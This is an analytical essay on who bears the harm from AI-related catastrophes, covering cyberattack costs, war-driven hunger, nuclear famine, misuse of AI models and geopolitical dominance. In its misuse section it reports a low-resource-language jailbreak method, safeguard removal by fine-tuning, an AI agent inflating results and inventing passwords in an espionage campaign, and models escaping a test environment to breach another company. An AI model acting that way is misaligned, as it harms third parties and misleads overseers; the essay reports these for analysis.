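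The White House put the total damage at around $10 billion. By that estimate, Merck and FedEx alone bore 13% of the damage, so the American relative burden in money was at least 3. The attack was aimed at Ukraine, which suffered far more in proportion to its size, but it also did expensive damage in countries that had no part in the conflict.

Accidents can spread along the same routes. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines in the United States cancelled thousands of flights, while China largely escaped because few Chinese companies used the product. If banks and hospitals come to depend on a few AI models, a failure in one of them could likewise do the most damage where people use it most, possibly the country that built it.

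Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled a much larger event. *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, describes a cyberattack on a major payments system. Businesses that cannot pay or receive money stop trading, supply chains break down and consumers lose confidence. On average, the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, most severely in the first, and recovers by the third. The scenario's three versions range from a $2.3 trillion loss with a 1-in-30-year probability to a $16 trillion loss with a 1-in-1,000-year probability.

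The United States loses the most, at $1.1 trillion, followed by China at $470 billion and Japan at $200 billion. Whether the relative burden on the United States is high or low depends on what counts as harm. The table uses round figures for national income, with the United States producing 26% of world output and China 17%.

| How to measure the harm | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars lost per person | 7.5 | 0.8 |
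| Share of income lost | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wellbeing lost, if extra money matters less to richer people (γ = 2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average American loses 7.5 times as many dollars as the average person in the world but also earns about six times as much, so the proportional loss is only slightly higher for Americans. The last row uses γ = 2 from Jones's model, which means that losing 1% of income hurts a rich person much less than a poor one. The result is rough because it compares Americans with a single hypothetical person who earns the world's average income.

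China's result is the same in all three rows because its income per head is close to the world average. The American results differ by a factor of almost 40 for the same event. A global planner would use the last row because planners compare wellbeing. An American government is more likely to think about the $1.1 trillion, which gives it a strong reason to protect payment systems even if it ignores other countries' losses.

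Lloyd's built much of this pattern into its model by estimating each country's exposure from its online commerce, financial services and financial markets, so economies that depend on these were bound to lose more. That assumption is reasonable, but the results are not evidence for it. Lloyd's points out that payment companies mostly run their own software and keep important systems separate. This makes a collapse of the whole network unlikely. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's as saying that attacks of this kind "have never been seen". Lloyd's also has a commercial interest in the subject because its members sell insurance against cyberattacks.

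Another gap is that the model counts lost output but not deaths. If power, water or hospital systems failed for weeks, poorer countries would have fewer digital services to lose, but also fewer spare generators and smaller savings. Counting deaths might therefore change the order of the countries.

A survey of experts by Saeri and colleagues indirectly supports the economic part of the Lloyd's pattern. The experts most often identified information, finance and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and the first two are large parts of a rich economy. The support is indirect because the experts rated sectors and types of people, such as AI users, rather than countries.

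Recovery is also unequal. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that private insurance is a poor way to compensate victims of AI where insurance markets are undeveloped. An American company might recover part of its losses from an insurer, while a shopkeeper in a country with little insurance would bear the whole loss. Comparing only the initial damage therefore overstates the developer nation's relative burden.

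### Hunger far from the fighting

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises the possibility that AI could cause a false alarm in a nuclear command system or escalate a crisis through an automated response. Either might contribute to a war. The fighting would kill people nearby, and a war can also cause hunger thousands of kilometres away by cutting exports of grain, fuel or fertiliser.

When food prices rise, countries that grow enough food often restrict exports to protect their own consumers, which raises prices further for importers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the number of countries restricting food exports rose from 3 to 26, according to *Impacts of the Russia-Ukraine War on Global Food Security*. Expensive fertiliser also led farmers in the United States and elsewhere to replace wheat and maize with soy, which needs less of it. People mostly use soy for animal feed and fuel,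 so the change risked making bread even more expensive.

*The Russia–Ukraine war disproportionately threatens the nutrition security of developing countries* explains that most countries in Asia and Africa do not grow enough food for themselves, so they suffer most when trade breaks down. The United States is less exposed because it exports large amounts of food and most of its households spend a small part of their income on food.

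A war in the Middle East in 2026 followed the same path, and this time a developer nation helped to start it. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February, and the Strait of Hormuz, a critical oil route, closed to shipping. In March, the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) forecast that 45 million more people would face acute hunger if oil stayed at around $100 a barrel until the end of June. Nearly 320 million people already faced acute hunger at the start of the year. Space War's *Feared global hunger crisis 'coming to pass' as Mideast war lingers* reports that a WFP official told AFP in June that the forecast was coming true.

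The expected increases were largest in regions that depend on imported food and fuel. World Food Program USA's *WFP Projects Food Insecurity Could Reach Record Levels* puts them at 24% in Asia, 21% in West and Central Africa, and 17% in East and Southern Africa.

Sri Lanka is vulnerable in several ways at once. It gets 63% of its energy from the Middle East, sells 45% of its tea exports to the Gulf, and receives 44% of its remittances from people working there. The war made food and fuel more expensive while threatening the wages that pay for them. World Food Program USA's *WFP warning becomes a reality for millions* estimates that up to 1.3 million more Sri Lankans could become unable to meet their basic food needs, on top of the 4.7 million who already could not before the war. In Afghanistan, the increase could be 2.3 million.

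These are projections, and WFP has a reason to emphasize the worst case because it depends on donations, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Higher fuel prices also hurt poor Americans, but measured by acute hunger, the relative burden of the United States is close to zero. Among the precedents that affected tens of millions of people, this one is the closest to a disaster that a developer nation can escape.

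### A nuclear war could reverse the pattern

Much of that protection could disappear if a war became nuclear. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Researchers disagree about how much soot there would be. According to *Extinction of the human species*, one group of modellers estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects.

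The first group combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have in the second year after a war, after its stored food had run out. The table shows a scenario in which international trade has stopped and people eat half of the grain that normally feeds animals. People "without food" are those a country could not supply with the minimum of 1,911 kilocalories a day, even if it fed as many people as it could.

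The last column gives a rough estimate of America's relative burden from famine alone, assuming that Americans normally have 3,000 to 3,700 kilocalories each per day, depending on how much they waste.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Share of world population without food | Change in US food | Change in China's food | US relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | +71% | −2% | 0 |
| 16 | 14% | −0.5% | −41% | 0 |
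| 27 | 21% | −33% | −60% | 0 |
| 37 | 31% | −60% | −75% | about 1 |
| 47 | 37% | −79% | −82% | about 1.7 |
| 150 | 80% | −99% | −99.6% | about 1.2 |

In the smallest war, the United States has more food than usual because it stops exporting and people eat grain meant for animals. It can feed its whole population even with 27 million tonnes of soot, a level that leaves more than a fifth of the world's people without food. With more soot than that, the cold ruins harvests across the northern mid-latitudes, and the United States loses its advantage.

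In the case with 47 million tonnes of soot, which represents a war between India and Pakistan, American food supplies fall by 79% and Indian supplies by only 18%, because India is warmer and further south. The famine could therefore kill a larger share of Americans than of Indians, although bombs and fallout would make the war far worse for Indians than these figures suggest.

China does worse than the United States in every case. With 16 million tonnes of soot, China loses two fifths of its food, while American supplies hardly change. The two countries leading AI development would therefore have different reasons to worry about a nuclear war between other countries.

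Which countries would face famine depends on who is right about soot. If Reisner and colleagues are right, a given war would be nearer the top of the table, where people in other countries starve but the United States avoids famine. A large war would bring famine to Americans as well if the first group is right.

The model leaves out several things that might save lives. Farmers could plant hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people could eat more seaweed and mushrooms, although these changes would be difficult to make in time for the second year. Sharing food would help more. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people ate all the crops meant for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across countries. Many of the famine deaths in the table therefore result from the assumption that trade stops.

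Food stores would delay the famine. Among the ten most populous countries, only China and Indonesia have larger stocks per person than the United States, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). India's stocks would last about four months. These estimates use stocks just before harvest in 2021, when they were lowest, so most countries would have more. If trade continued, food would last longer in many countries but run out sooner in the United States. An American government that considered only its own citizens would therefore have a reason to stop exports immediately, which would shift more of the deaths abroad.

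If the United States took part in the war, its relative burden would be much higher for deaths from the explosions themselves. The largest case in the table, with 4,400 weapons and 360 million direct deaths, assumes attacks on the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Those seven countries together have less than a third of the world's people, so their average relative burden would be more than 3.

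Advanced AI could make attacks on a developer nation more likely. An enemy that feared American or Chinese AI might destroy the data centres that run it and their power supplies. Conventional strikes might kill relatively few people but could shut down services that banks, hospitals and factories use every day. The developer nation would suffer the infrastructure failure as well as the war, while food-importing countries would still go hungry.

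## Misuse of the developer nation's AI against people abroad

People who misuse an AI model choose their victims, and may pick a bank, ministry or hospital far from the country that built the model. The developer nation's share of the harm therefore depends on which targets attackers prefer and how well those targets can defend themselves. Most of the evidence so far concerns cyberattacks.

### How attackers get a model

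The simplest way to use a foreign model is to pay for access. American companies run their strongest models on their own computers, and customers in most countries send requests over the internet. The companies can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and train their models to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards are imperfect, but an attacker has to keep getting past them and can lose access at any moment.

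Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download. People can run such an open-weight model on their own computers without any supplier's permission. They can also remove its safeguards by training it further (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. The developer might not notice the theft for months and could not switch off the stolen copy.

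How well victims can defend themselves also depends on their resources. A large bank can pay for a security team and equip it with a model as strong as the attacker's. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, cite research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets. AI strengthens these organisations' attackers, but the organisations have trouble using it for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same reasoning to whole countries.

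### An American model in a Chinese espionage campaign

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations and breached a handful. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In the ten days after detecting the operation, the company closed the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

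During the spying operation, the model's reports frequently overstated its findings and occasionally included made-up information, such as passwords that did not work. They also presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check the results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure measures labour, not damage, and most of the attempts seem to have failed. Labour still matters because a shortage of skilled hackers has long limited the number of attacks. A group that fails against most of its targets can still do well if each attempt takes little effort.

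Anthropic says the targets were in several countries, which it does not name. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. These details are not enough to compare the burden on each country. Some of the technology companies could well have been American, so the case may not be a good example of harm outside the developer nation. Both developer nations were involved, since an American company built the model and the operators worked for the Chinese state. If a third country's ministry was among the victims, it had no influence over the company or the operators.

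All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models. The company had a reason to understate the episode, because its safeguards had failed, and a reason to exaggerate it, because it recommends its models for cyber defence. If the operators had used downloaded model weights, no AI company could have noticed. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who used paid services, where someone could stop them.

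### The United States cuts off foreign users

The American government tried a much blunter remedy in June 2026. At the time, Anthropic had two new models with strong hacking abilities. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 was a more specialised model for selected organisations.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

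According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view. It also conceded that no developer can currently make safeguards that can't be bypassed, and that someone would probably find a general way past Fable's eventually.

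Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. The partners were around 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The commerce secretary ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic tightened its safeguards and then, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

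Restricting access to AI by nationality makes some sense if the aim is to stop foreign attackers, wherever their victims live. It does not stop an American from attacking people abroad, and it takes a useful tool away from foreign hospitals and banks. The French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight.

The order may also set a precedent, since lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski consider it the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chips and the transfer of model weights. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

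### Can a country lose its defences but keep its attackers?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the episode that a country could lose access to frontier AI for defence and still face attackers using AI that is almost as capable. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so defenders elsewhere mostly depend on companies in those two countries for the best tools. A foreign government can cut off that access within days. Attackers depend much less on its permission, since they can download open-weight models or misuse an ordinary commercial account.

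AI also helps defenders. In July 2025 a Google AI system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Until then only attackers had known of the flaw, and developers were able to fix it before anyone exploited it. Other systems sort alerts, review code and rank repairs by urgency.

If attackers can evade the controls, defenders can too, since any country may download the same open weights that criminals use. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that this gives defenders a fallback, and recommend that governments store weights on their own computers. But running the largest open models takes dozens of specialised chips and people who know how to use them. Open models would also be somewhat weaker than the best closed models, which some attackers would still reach through paid accounts. However, a weaker model is often good enough for routine defensive work.

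Woodward and Rogoyski also qualify their argument by noting that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The AI-assisted campaigns observed so far have exploited old software, default passwords and services that should never have been open to the internet. They therefore describe a country's exposure to losing frontier models as "prospective rather than immediate". They think better basic security would almost certainly protect a government with little money more than training its own model would. On this view, the 18 days without Fable 5 probably did little harm to organisations that had not installed last year's updates.

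That reassurance may not last. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested models on a simulated attack against a company and found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart from 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Even a well-defended organisation can be vulnerable to a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, so early access to the models that find such flaws becomes more valuable as the models improve.

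### What happens when anyone can download the model

When a developer releases a model's weights, attackers and defenders can download the same model, and the developer cannot take it back. The effect on people abroad depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model. British and American government institutes compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models. They asked the models to exploit 41 real flaws in browser software and, in a separate test, to work through a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

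| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited with the most severe result | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the simulated network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Attempts that reached the end of the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3, an open model, scored far below the closed models, but its one complete success was important because only closed models had managed it before. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful despite its lower scores.

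Open models still lag behind closed ones on such tasks, but the gap is narrowing, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. While it lasts, defenders who have the best closed models can find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model capable of exploiting them. This head start helps much less where organisations take a year to install a repair, even if someone else found the flaw.

A government has more power over future releases than over past ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing might restrict its companies' models if, for example, somebody misused them against Chinese interests. If the analysts are right, attacks that hurt only foreigners would be less likely to lead to restrictions, as one would expect when the harm falls outside a government's own country.

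But restricting access to AI models also harms people. When the United States considered limiting access to Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, a group of companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Many of these companies profit from open models, and the leading closed-model developers, which compete with them, did not sign on. Both sides have commercial interests, which is a reason for caution, but the defensive argument is strongest for countries without a frontier developer of their own.

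### Who hears about a danger first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. People worldwide use this cryptography, but they did not all learn of the weaknesses at the same time.

The American government heard about the weaknesses first. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The statement mentions no other government. Some large American companies also heard about the weaknesses before the public did. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes an Axios report that eight of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government's public call for better encryption after private briefings.

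That call came on 2 December, when American agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, an official of Britain's NCSC told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

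Claessens (2026) reported in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the concerns only after the American warning, and that German authorities were considering whether to shorten their deadlines for replacing old encryption. Washington may also have told some of these governments privately. Countries without close ties to American intelligence probably learned of the problem from the news.

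There is good reason to tell few people about a weakness at first, because anyone who knows it exists can start looking for it, and even a vague description may help. The companies have withheld their methods for this reason. But intelligence agencies break codes as well as protect them, so the first government to hear of a weakness could use it against others before they fix it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret the Windows flaw that later helped NotPetya spread. Nothing public suggests that the NSA exploited the new weaknesses, and its call to replace the old encryption helps potential targets everywhere.

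The practical damage from a late warning may be small in this case. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. The British official said that these standards already protect about 70% of British internet traffic and that automatic updates will extend them to most people's devices. The official also did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. People whose devices no longer receive updates are at greater risk, and they are more common in poor countries.

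A June 2026 executive order lets AI companies submit frontier models to the US government up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the process is voluntary and that the White House planned to keep its details secret. In July, Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a defensive security model.

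Britain again does better than most. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. But testing a model is different from using it to protect power stations, and when Mythos 5 first became available again in June, the known recipients were American. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that companies set up priority access for cyber agencies and infrastructure operators in allied countries, so that they keep their tools even when a government restricts access for everyone else. That would help Britain, France and Japan, but it might leave out the countries where most people outside the developer nations live.

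Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that middle powers are stronger if they work together. A group of them could bargain for access and share what it learned. But the developer nation could still refuse to grant access.

### Weaker safeguards in other languages

Companies train and test their safeguards mostly in widely spoken languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help with 79% of the requests, compared with fewer than 1% in English. Developers have replaced GPT-4 many times since, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The problem may have shrunk but not disappeared, because these languages still have less training data and fewer testers.

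A gap in an AI model's safeguards in one language can harm people who don't speak it. An attacker in any country can translate a request into Zulu, translate the answer back and use it against a company in Texas. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, a gap in one language endangers everybody, so American companies have a selfish reason to close it.

Unlike some other kinds of misuse, fraud and incitement only work on people who understand the language. If a model writes fluent Zulu but its developer has barely tested it in that language, the people it helps to deceive will mostly be Zulu speakers, few of whom live in the United States or China. Almost all of their losses would fall outside those two developer nations.

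### How often are the developer's own people the victims?

Most criminals want money, and much of the world's money is in the United States. Ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment, often name their victims online. In most counts, about half of the named victims are in the United States. If every attack did equal harm, the relative burden would be about 12, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. The foreign share would be about 50%, far below the 96% for extinction.

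These counts omit many victims who paid quickly and probably miss small organisations in poor countries. The same financial loss also hurts a village clinic much more than a large company. Even so, an American government that cared only about Americans would have plenty of reason to fight ordinary cybercrime.

Some of the developer nation's effort to prevent misuse also protects people abroad. If a company trains its model to refuse to help with ransomware, the refusal protects a hospital in Ghana as well as one in Ohio, and the company would have trouble limiting this protection to Americans. Early warnings and access to the best defensive models are easier to reserve for one's own side, so they are the protections most likely to be shared unequally.

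Accidents can also harm companies in the developer nation. In July 2026 several OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. They see the incident as neither deliberate misuse nor a rebellion, though many journalists wrote that the models had gone rogue.

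Ordinary crime is a poor guide to catastrophe, however. The 2025 espionage campaign and a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government both fell far short of the highest severity level in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, although the ransomware attack led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Nobody has yet misused AI on a catastrophic scale, so there is no record of how the victims of such misuse are distributed across countries.

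People who want to kill on that scale, unlike people who want money, would target an enemy, which might be the United States or a neighbour with weak defences. In a war between two countries that build no frontier AI, each side might use downloaded models to attack the other's power grid and hospitals. The developer nation's relative burden would be close to zero unless the malware spread as NotPetya did. Someone who released an engineered virus would have much less control over who died, so the relative American burden would be closer to the 0.5 to 1.5 that seems plausible for large pandemics.

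A developer nation's government could also use its own models to attack another country. It could try to confine the damage to that country more carefully than a criminal or terrorist would, and it might benefit if the attack succeeded. The developer nation's relative burden would then be negative, although retaliation could quickly raise it again.

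## Subordination of other nations to an AI that its developer controls

An AI system can do exactly what its developers intended and still be a catastrophe for people in other countries. If the system is so powerful that no other state could withstand an attack, the government that controls it can force other countries to comply without attacking them. That government's citizens might lose nothing or even gain, so the gap between the developer nation and everyone else could be wider than in any other outcome.

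### Obedience helps whoever gives the orders

People abroad benefit from alignment because an obedient AI is less likely to kill everyone against its controllers' wishes, but they don't control the AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests. States that put power first would then tend to gain influence over states that don't, which could end in catastrophe even if every system were aligned.

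Better alignment also removes a practical obstacle to domination, because a government would hesitate to run its army or spy agencies with AI systems that might ignore orders or turn against it. An AI trained only to obey would carry out orders to crush a peaceful neighbour, which human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse.

People in other nations may still be better off with alignment than without it, depending on how bad subordination would be. In a hypothetical case, alignment lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 1% but raises the chance of subordination from 5% to 10%. People in other nations then avoid four percentage points of one risk and take on five of the other, so they gain overall unless subordination is more than 80% as bad as death.

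### How one economy could outgrow the rest

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan for middle powers in its newsletter. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in data centres under American jurisdiction. The United States might then produce, for example, 99% of world GDP, and middle powers would by default be "left in the dust".

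The reasoning behind such a figure appears in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies today grow at roughly steady rates, so a country eight times as large as another stays about eight times as large. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant, its output is

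Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

The table applies this equation to two countries that don't trade or copy each other's technology. One starts with twice the output of the other and grows at 2% a year, while the smaller one grows at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |
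| 49.5 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

The smaller country never gets poorer. It doubles its output while the larger one grows a hundredfold, mostly in the last ten years.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow together as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Forethought considers it plausible that a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

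Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines a sudden break that temporarily cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leading country might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year, or it could withdraw from trade gradually and avoid most of the loss.

Forethought's 2025 essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection, since China and Japan caught up quickly in the 20th century by adopting technologies that others had developed. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, which would make Americans poorer in the short run and offend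 many people's belief in free trade and democracy. Forethought thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies form a bloc that leaves authoritarian countries behind.

Britain and Japan would be inside that bloc, so Forethought's newer claim that middle powers fall behind by default is stronger than its earlier analysis supports. Fast AI progress might partly justify the newer claim. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter said that leaks and spying happen at human pace. If AI were rapidly improving itself, a head start of years, or perhaps months, might be enough to leave middle powers behind.

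*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model from RAND, an American research institute, to simulate 4,000 races between a leader and a follower and test how often an early lead lasts. The leader starts with better technology, wider use of AI and more hardware, and each of these can reinforce the others. Better AI gets used more, and that use produces lessons that improve the AI and income that pays for more hardware.

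In 20 to 24% of the runs, depending on the settings, the follower tended to catch up. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap kept growing but was still small, with the leader about 30% richer on average. Longer head starts made the 100-fold gap more common. Nearly all the runs with that gap included AI that accelerates its own improvement, though about 4% reached it without such AI.

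These percentages depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma had no historical data for several of the most important inputs and deliberately drew them from very wide ranges. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it. It is still useful for showing that a lasting lead doesn't require an unusual combination of assumptions. Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small.

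### From wealth to a decisive advantage

Other nations may still be able to resist a rich country. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, stresses that a state with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. The AI would have to do specific jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this conversion might not work at all.

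Countries have used technological advantages to overpower others before. A paper on international security from OpenAI describes how the marine chronometer, invented for commercial shipping, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine later extended European military power further. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its opponents' lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology proved decisive. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a short time and give its owners "complete dominance".

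But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. The leap in capability must be very fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up by building similar systems, or interfere once they saw what was coming. The AI must also defeat nuclear deterrence, so the other side can no longer threaten to destroy a few American cities in return.

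Some analysts think AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies, as Rendall and colleagues report, that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligence directed them. Others think spies would steal any advantage before it became permanent. Rendall and colleagues leave the question open, comparing people who speculate about what superintelligence could do to a deterrent with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

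Fearon's objection applies to nuclear powers, a small minority of states. The leader in AI would not have to find Russian submarines to impose its will on a country with no nuclear deterrent and no nuclear ally. The strongest states could already do this to many weak ones, but they mostly don't conquer them, partly because invasion is expensive and occupation even more so. If AI made both cheap, weak states would lose some of that protection long before any country had a decisive advantage over all the others.

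Experts disagree about whether a few countries will keep their lead in AI. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 350 people around the world with knowledge of foreign policy and AI. For 2035, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% answered near the middle of the scale, so the nearly even split reflects firm disagreement rather than shared uncertainty.

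### What a weaker country could do about it

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and co-authors, gives the most pessimistic account for outsiders. It assumes that how good a country's best AI is at AI research soon determines everything else, and that no international agreement stops dangerous development. The superpowers then race for superintelligence. Either one of them wins permanent dominance, a country that is falling behind starts a war, or everyone loses control of the AI.

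Middle powers have few ways to influence this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threats would be hard to believe, because AI research advances gradually and a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for whoever started it.

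The remaining strategy, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must be the first to build overwhelmingly capable AI, keep control of it, avoid war with its rivals, and then respect its partner's sovereignty. If it did not, the partner would have "absolutely no recourse". If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of going well once the earlier ones had, the wager would have a 41% chance of succeeding.

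Staying neutral might be no better, because a neutral country faces the same risks of war and loss of control and has no claim on the winner's gratitude. The Vassal's Wager describes how little a middle power can change more than it identifies a mistake in taking sides. Its account also depends on the assumption that AI research determines everything. If factories, energy and trade still matter, a country behind in AI has more to bargain with.

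Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace treat that assumption as one possibility among several in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. Their four scenarios differ in how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of open-source and other cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". Fast progress and a large premium produce "Chokepoint World", where one company or a small group has AI that others cannot copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the world divides into countries with access and countries without. The other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", have slower progress, a smaller premium, or both.

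Chokepoint World is the only scenario that resembles subordination. In it, a middle power's best chance may be to control something the leader needs, such as a step in chipmaking. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for such a position now, because it is useful in almost every scenario and most valuable in the worst one. The scenarios also make the danger easier to track. If cheap models stay close behind the best ones, the world is moving away from Chokepoint World, however fast AI advances.

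Other researchers expect middle powers to keep more control. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that although none of them can match the United States or China alone, together they can preserve a real choice. Both arguments apply when many sellers offer AI, but much less so if a government decides to keep the best AI off the market.

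### Dependence today

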